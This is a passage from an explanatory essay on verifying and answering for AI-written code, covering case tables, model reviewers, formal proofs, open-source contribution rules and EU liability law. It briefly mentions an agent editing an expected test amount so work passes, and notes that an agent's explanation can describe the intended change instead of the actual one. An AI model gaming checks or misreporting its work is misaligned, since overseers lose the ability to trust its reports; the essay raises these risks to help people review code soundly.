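| £40 | £10 | £0 | £40 | £10 |

The first three columns describe an order, and the last two give the correct result of cancelling it. The owner can check every row without knowing Python, much as they could read a refund rule in a DSL. If an agent edits an expected amount, the diff shows one changed number. The shop could also forbid agents from editing the file.

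The owner needs to understand the shop's rules and think of the cases that matter. The table above leaves out a customer who paid £40 by card and £10 by voucher and has already got £5 back on the card. That customer should get £35 on the card and the full £10 voucher. A program that subtracts the £5 from both amounts, without going below zero, passes all three rows but refunds only £5 of this customer's voucher. Adding the row is easy once somebody has thought of it, but adding every possible row soon becomes impractical because each new yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of combinations.

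Somebody also has to check the small program that reads the table and runs the cases:

```python
for row in read_table("refund_cases.csv"):
    order = make_order(row)
    cancel(order)
    assert card_refund(order) == row.back_to_card
```

The last line compares the card refund with the table, but no line checks the voucher, so the voucher column could contain anything and the tests would still pass. Even someone who can't read the program can catch this by changing a voucher amount to £99 and checking whether the tests fail. Fowler notes that programs like this used to take a lot of work to write and maintain, but now take little work with AI.

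### A second model as reviewer

People can also have a second model review what the first one wrote. It can return comments within minutes and read many changes at once. Cindy Sridharan, whom Fowler quotes, uses 70% of her daily AI tokens to verify patches and 20% to 30% to create them. She says this verification got rid of problems she had six months earlier.

Models can find real faults. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview search open-source projects for security flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were high or critical in severity.

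These percentages measure how often the model was right when it reported a flaw, not how many flaws it missed. A reviewer that reports one real bug and misses nine others would score 100%. The model's reports also created work for people. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the model's 23,019 findings by 22 May 2026. Anthropic attributed this to a shortage of people to check them. A company that adds a model reviewer may likewise have less code to read but will have to check the model's comments.

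In studies of everyday code review, AI reviewers have not always sped up the process. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises earlier research in which they sometimes reduced manual effort but could also add comments without shortening the wait for a decision. Developers were more likely to act on comments with concrete code suggestions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) hypothesises that AI review speeds up well-structured changes from people but slows down changes from simple rule-based bots, because the bots' changes are often larger and less focused.

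A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the author. Suppose the first model gets vouchers wrong in 10% of its attempts, and the second overlooks 20% of such mistakes. If their errors are independent, only 2% of attempts end with the mistake in the shop's software. But if both models are given the same prompt, "refund the payment", and neither is given the voucher policy, the second may approve nearly all the wrong versions, leaving the figure close to 10%. Using a model from another company wouldn't necessarily help, because it would lack the policy too. Giving the second model the owner's table of cases or a written policy would help more.

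When one model reviews another's code, a person still has to know what the software is for, well enough to brief the reviewing model and settle disagreements between the two. For example, if the first model keeps the delivery charge and the second flags this as an error, a person has to decide which is right.

### Proofs instead of reading

Formal verification could let people stop reading some code. Somebody writes a specification in a formal notation, and a model writes both the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, prefers this to having people review generated code. He argues that models are well suited to writing proofs because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try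 again.

A person then has to read only the specification, but it has to be the right one. Take a program that sorts a list of names. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order, meaning that no name comes before one that should precede it. This program meets it:

```python
def sort(names):
    return []
```

An empty list contains no names in the wrong order, so a model could prove this program correct, and the proof would be valid. We could add that the output must contain every name in the input and no others. Now the program can't return an empty list, unless the input is empty too, but it can turn Bob, Ann, Bob into Ann, Bob and lose a customer. The specification needs to count:

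1. For any two positions *i* < *j*, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].
2. For every name *x*, the output contains *x* exactly as many times as the input did.

The past tense in the second condition matters. If the specification compares the output with the input list as it stands after the program runs, the program could empty that list, return an empty list, and satisfy both conditions.

Even the corrected specification might not be what the shop wants. By default, Python sorts all capital letters before all lowercase ones, so "de Souza" comes after "Zhang". If ≤ means Python's order, a program proved to meet the specification will still put "de Souza" at the bottom of the customer list.

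A specification for refunds can go wrong in the same way. If the shop requires only that it never refund more than a customer paid, a program that never refunds anybody meets the specification. Wayne (2026) explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a notation for describing how systems behave over time, has separate symbols for "always" and "eventually". The shop needs both, because refunds must always stay within what the customer paid and a cancelled order must eventually be refunded. Wayne also warns that a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, so a proof about the design may not cover the program the shop runs.

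### How often do verified programs do the wrong thing?

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how informative a verifier's approval is. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers use an `ensures` clause to state what must be true when a piece of code finishes, and Dafny tries to prove it. The researchers rebuilt another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 and had the model write ten programs for each of 164 short exercises.

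Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had checked things like whether they would finish running, but not whether they gave the right answer. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a clause that referred to a separately defined specification. This shows the limits of the 99.1% figure more than those of the model, because the original method didn't ask for such clauses. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that a clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

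Their own system requires the reference, but a specification can still be too weak. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and Dafny accepts it. The specification's name, `MaxCorrect`, might well reassure a hurried reviewer.

When they ran their system's verified programs on tests the system hadn't seen, 11.48% failed in one set of exercises and 14.82% in another, or about one program in eight. Weak specifications are the likely cause, although a faulty test or a mistake in translating the programs from Dafny into Rust could also make a program fail. The exercises were much smaller than the shop's software.

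Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the assumptions and the level of detail. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but the sorting example supports their conclusion. They also consider the method excellent for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 translate a software kit's code into formal notation, and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Finding bugs this way doesn't require a perfect specification, because people can check each bug separately.

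### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The specifications came from fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-byte inputs alone, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

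EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test starts running a library's code. The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error means reading or writing memory that the program shouldn't touch, and an assertion is a check that programmers put in the code.

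The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. Each program does one thing at a time and contains all the code it needs. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test program never reaches, or bugs that don't stop that program from exiting normally. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some programs that Claude couldn't find proofs for.

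OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take a person 450,000 hours, but nobody has to, because the proof checker in a system called Rocq checked them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library triggered by certain inputs.

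If the shop used one of these libraries, its staff would have less reason to worry that a strange file could crash its software. But a proof that the code won't crash wouldn't help with refunds, because a program can pay out a voucher in cash without crashing. Proving that a program gives the right answers requires a specification of those answers. OpenNET reports that Claude proved Linux's zlib code correct against RFC 1950, the public standard that defines the zlib compression format, but no public standard defines the shop's voucher policy.

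A proof also depends on its assumptions. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed another version of zlib, one with a correctness proof in the language Lean. The test found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, which the proof didn't cover. Anthropic's proofs are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on a compiler being correct, but they do depend on the model of the processor and of Linux. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but still doesn't feel much more confident on hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

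### Understanding in order to take part

All these methods treat review as a way to find out whether the code is right. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Geoffrey Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, calls this understanding to verify and considers it a slightly wrong answer to why people should understand code. Verification ends in approval or rejection, and agents are getting better at it. Litt thinks people should also understand code so that they can participate. A project goes through many rounds with an agent, and people need a rich set of concepts to come up with ideas for the next round.

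For example, an employee might confirm that every row of the refund table passes and still not learn that the software records card payments and vouchers separately. Someone who knows this could suggest letting customers take their whole refund as a voucher, perhaps with £5 extra. Reviewing the refunds for correctness would not have led to this idea, because they were already correct.

Litt's reason for understanding code still holds if agents make fewer mistakes, but it gets weaker if they also get better at proposing what to build, although the owner may still want to decide that. It's unclear how much of the code people need to understand to take part. The voucher idea requires knowing that there are two kinds of payment, which an employee could learn from a diagram. Willison (2026) takes Litt to mean that you should understand code deeply enough to participate further, which for many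 changes may not require understanding every line.

Code review has long served purposes besides catching bugs. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* lists passing on knowledge, introducing newcomers to a project and keeping team members aware of each other's work. A team that hands review to a model or a proof checker might lose these benefits even if no more bugs get through.

### Explanations, quizzes and small models

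Litt has an agent write an explanation of each change. It starts with background about the existing system, then gives the goal and the main idea, and only then gets to the code. An ordinary diff lists files in alphabetical order, while what Litt calls a "literate diff" is prose that goes through the changes in a sensible order, with pieces of code where they belong. For the voucher fix, it might begin like this:

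> Customers can pay partly by voucher. Until now, the shop stored one total for each order, so customers who cancelled got the voucher amount back as cash. This change stores the card payment separately and refunds only that amount to the card.

A reader of this paragraph knows what to look for in the code. They might also notice that it doesn't mention giving the voucher back. But an agent's explanation can describe the intended change instead of the actual one, which would mislead readers who trust it enough to skip the code. Litt reads the explanation first but still reads the diff afterwards.

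Each explanation ends with a five-question quiz, because it's easy to read something without taking it in. Litt won't send code to others without passing the quiz, and follows the same rule when reviewing theirs. This slows the work to a pace a person can follow. For the voucher fix, a good question would be what a customer gets back after paying £40 by card and £10 by voucher. But the agent writes the questions, so the quiz probably won't cover a case the agent missed.

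Litt also has agents build what he calls micro-worlds, small interactive models that show how a system works. One was a debugger for an interpreter of the language Prolog, which let him step backwards and forwards through a program as it ran. Another helped him move his website to a framework he didn't know. Claude had written a script for the move, but Litt could only say that it looked about right. He then had Claude build a control panel where he carried out the move step by step, with the old and new sites side by side. He felt he understood the new site about as well as if he had done the work by hand, in much less time.

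The shop could build a page where employees place and cancel pretend orders and see where the money goes. The page should run the shop's real refund code with a fake payment company behind it. If an agent instead wrote a separate simulation of refunds, employees would see the agent's version of the refund rules, including any mistakes.

All of this comes from Litt's own practice. He reports that many coworkers find the explanations valuable, but he gives no measurements of time saved or faults found, and he acknowledges a bias towards Notion, where he writes and shares many of them. Quizzes have the most support from other sources. Some of the practitioners Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed also require developers to pass a quiz before merging code, and education experiments have often found that quizzes help people remember what they read. Explanations have little outside support beyond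 the two top scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, who had asked the assistant questions about the code it generated.

Researchers could test these methods without much difficulty by planting faults in AI-written changes, giving some reviewers only the diff and others the diff with an explanation or a quiz, and comparing how many faults each group found in the same time. To test understanding in Litt's second sense, researchers would also have to ask reviewers what they would build next and have someone judge the answers, which is harder to do fairly.

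## Who answers for code that a model wrote?

Even careful reviewers miss faults. Suppose a customer cancels an order, and the shop's software subtracts an earlier £5 card refund from their £10 voucher as well, so they get back only £5 of the voucher's value. The customer complains and wants the missing £5, an explanation, and assurance that the shop will fix the fault for everyone. "Accountability" can mean providing any of these, but not all of them require someone to understand the code.

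### Paying, explaining and putting it right

The owner or an insurer can pay a customer £5 without knowing anything about the code, because payment requires only money and a duty to pay. Finding the other customers who lost money takes more work, but an employee could do it from the accounts by comparing what each customer paid with what they got back.

An explanation has to cover what the software did and why the shop let it do that. An agent can probably trace the missing £5 to the extra subtraction. An employee who can't read code can check this on a practice copy by cancelling two orders, one with an earlier refund and one without. Such checks work less well for faults that depend on rare timing, because nobody can reproduce them at will. The code doesn't show whether somebody chose the rule or the agent guessed it, so the shop can learn that only from people's memories or written records.

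Fixing the problem takes authority as well as knowledge. The owner can stop the losses today without understanding the code, by switching off automatic refunds and having an employee issue them by hand. But to correct the calculation without breaking something else, a programmer or an agent needs a theory of the program.

So answering for code does require someone who can tell what it does when that means explaining it or making a lasting repair, but not when it means paying. Different people can do these three things.

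### People who answer for software they have never read

The head of a bank answers for millions of lines of code and may never have read any of them. Programmers similarly answer for the libraries they use, which they may not have read either. The shop's programmers probably haven't read the library that encrypts its customers' card details, and they would be foolish to write their own.

Several things make this workable. A contract with the payment company can settle who bears the loss if a payment goes astray. Tests show the owner whether refunds work in the cases someone thought to test. Insurance covers rare disasters, although an insurer can't tell a customer why their voucher lost value. If something breaks, the owner can call a programmer who knows the system.

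Licences for free libraries usually disclaim liability, so the company using the library usually pays for the harm a flaw causes. In March 2017, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free library for building websites, announced a serious flaw and released a fix. The credit-reporting company Equifax told its staff to install the fix but left one system without it, and attackers used the flaw to steal data about roughly 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission and other authorities. To prevent the theft, Equifax needed to know where it used Struts and check that the fix was installed. Nobody there needed to understand the library's code, because the maintainers had already repaired it.

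Managers and library users therefore show that people can answer for code without understanding it. But they rely on somebody else who does understand it, which weakens the comparison with unread AI-written code. Thousands of users find faults in a popular library or compiler and benefit from each repair, but only one shop uses the shop's refund code. The shop's owner can still call an expert, but the expert would have to learn the system while customers wait for their money. Programmers also have a reason to be careful, because they may lose their jobs if they keep making expensive mistakes. An agent has no job to lose, although the company selling it can lose customers.

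An agent could be the expert on call if it diagnosed and repaired unfamiliar code reliably enough. The code's owner would then be in much the same position as someone who employs a good programmer. Teams that ship unread code are counting on agents being that reliable.

### When the approver takes the blame

Many companies have a named person approve each change, so that somebody is responsible for it. But that person may not be able to judge what they approve.

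In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that the focus on the pilots' errors drew attention away from the automation, which had left them to take over at the hardest moment.

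Britain's Post Office scandal is closer to the shop's situation, though it didn't involve AI. People who ran post office branches had to sign off accounts produced by a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, they couldn't properly investigate because they had no access to the system's inner workings. The Post Office made them pay the difference, and courts convicted hundreds of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

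A code reviewer can end up in a milder version of this position. Suppose a developer has to approve 40 changes a day, each 66 lines long, the median for AI-written changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. At 400 lines an hour, reading them all would take 6.6 hours. If the developer skims them and a faulty change breaks refunds, the project's history will show the developer's name beside that change, but not the name of the manager who set the workload.

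Naming an approver is still useful if they have enough time, know what the system should do, and can reject a change without getting into trouble. A company could test this by adding a few faulty changes to the review queue and counting how many get approved. If most do, naming an approver has given the company someone to blame without making its software much safer.

### What Linux and LLVM ask of contributors

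Open-source maintainers often get code from strangers who may never come back. They can't sue or fire these strangers, so they depend on contributors who can explain and fix their own changes. The Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and LLVM (a collection of tools for building compilers) both accept AI-assisted code under written rules.

| | Linux kernel | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| What must contributors disclose? | Which tools they used, for which parts, with what prompts, and how they tested the result, if a tool created a meaningful amount of the content | That a tool generated a substantial amount of the content |
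| Who signs? | A person; AI agents must not add the sign-off line | No special signature, but the contributor is always the author and "fully accountable" |
| Must they read the code? | Yes, all of it | Yes, before asking anyone else to review it |
| Must they be able to explain it? | Yes, they must understand and be able to defend everything | They "should be able to answer questions about their work" |
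| What if they can't? | Maintainers may reject the change without a detailed review | Maintainers can demand a justification and, eventually, have the discussion locked |

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* explains that the "Signed-off-by" line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which only a human can legally do. The certificate is mainly a statement that the person has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, and it doesn't certify that anybody understands the code. The duty to understand comes from a separate page of the same documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which tells people not to submit a change they can't defend.

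The Linux kernel's disclosure rules changed twice in 2026. Contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI model, until developers objected that this gave software companies free advertising and proposed writing just "LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentions that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags. The maintainers decided to drop the tag at a summit in Prague on 8 October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Antipov (2026), in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат*, reported on 26 October that the requirement had been removed from the documentation and the tool that checks patches.

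The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is therefore misleading. The kernel's guidelines still ask contributors to be open about their use of AI, but in sentences rather than a tag. Maintainers suggested doing this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when somebody finds a terrible defect, nobody will easily be able to tell whether a model wrote the code. A tag on a tenth of the changes wouldn't have been reliable evidence either. But a cover letter isn't part of the code's recorded history, so an investigator would have to look for it in the mailing-list archive.

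Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes restrictions on AI tools but expects developers to "understand what they are doing". He asked sarcastically whether the kernel should also forbid compilers, so that developers could prove they understand their programs by writing assembly. In the same month, he posted patches that Claude Code had written under his direction to fix an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. Slashdot quotes a report that reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. Torvalds passed the work to a developer who had tackled the problem before. Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, but the patches he directed still needed review, and the kernel had other people who could find the fault and take over.

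LLVM's rules make somebody answerable for the code, but LLVM justifies them by reviewers' limited time. It calls a change "extractive" if the work of reviewing it outweighs the benefit to the project. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, apart from one bot that helps maintain build files. It also forbids people to use AI on the easy problems set aside for newcomers, because future maintainers learn the code by solving them.

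It is hard to check whether contributors understand their code when all contact is in writing. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported that the kernel developer David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who would pass his questions to the tool that had produced the patch. The Rust project has the same problem, and Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, writes that polished work no longer indicates "effort and understanding". The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing code with LLMs* therefore tells contributors to find a willing reviewer before they start and to keep each change small enough for both of them to understand every part. It also bans descriptions and comments written by a model, so contributors must describe the change in their own words. Someone determined to cheat could still do so, but pasting in a model's answers would clearly break the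 rules.

Other projects have different priorities. GCC, the compiler collection, rejects any legally significant AI-generated code except tests, even from a contributor who understands every line. *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (2026) attributes this policy mainly to worries about where the code comes from and whether GCC may legally distribute it. Debian, which packages Linux and other software into a complete system, allows AI-assisted work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, reports that the project encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it.

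### What European law requires of software makers

Companies that sell software also have legal duties, which the European Union recently extended with the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers the security of "products with digital elements", such as baby monitors, smartwatches and apps. The shop's website probably isn't such a product, but a phone app that the shop gave its customers probably would be.

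As of December 2026, only part of the Act applies to software makers. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties took effect on 11 September, as planned. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident.

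Stanislavova (2026) reports in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that the main requirements still start in December 2027, and the text of the Act gives the date as 11 December. From then on, makers must assess the security risks of a product, release it without known exploitable flaws, and keep a list of its main components. They must test it regularly and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also take reasonable care when they build in other people's components, including free libraries, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else wrote the code. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

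The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale or into use after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The revised directive explicitly treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. It covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data, such as family photos deleted by a faulty update. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer with the missing £5 would have to rely on consumer or contract law. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is not.

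Both laws make a company responsible for the product, whether its own programmers, a contractor or an agent wrote the code, but neither requires any person to understand that code. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, by requiring the final report on a severe incident to give the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered it. A company could use an agent to find that cause, as long as the answer was right. Of all these rules, only those of the open-source projects require a person to understand a change, and Linux states the duty more firmly than LLVM.

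A company that doesn't understand its code can still have to pay damages under the Product Liability Directive. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It isn't enough to show that its own staff didn't understand the code. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but that will be hard if neither its staff nor any outside expert can explain how the software works.
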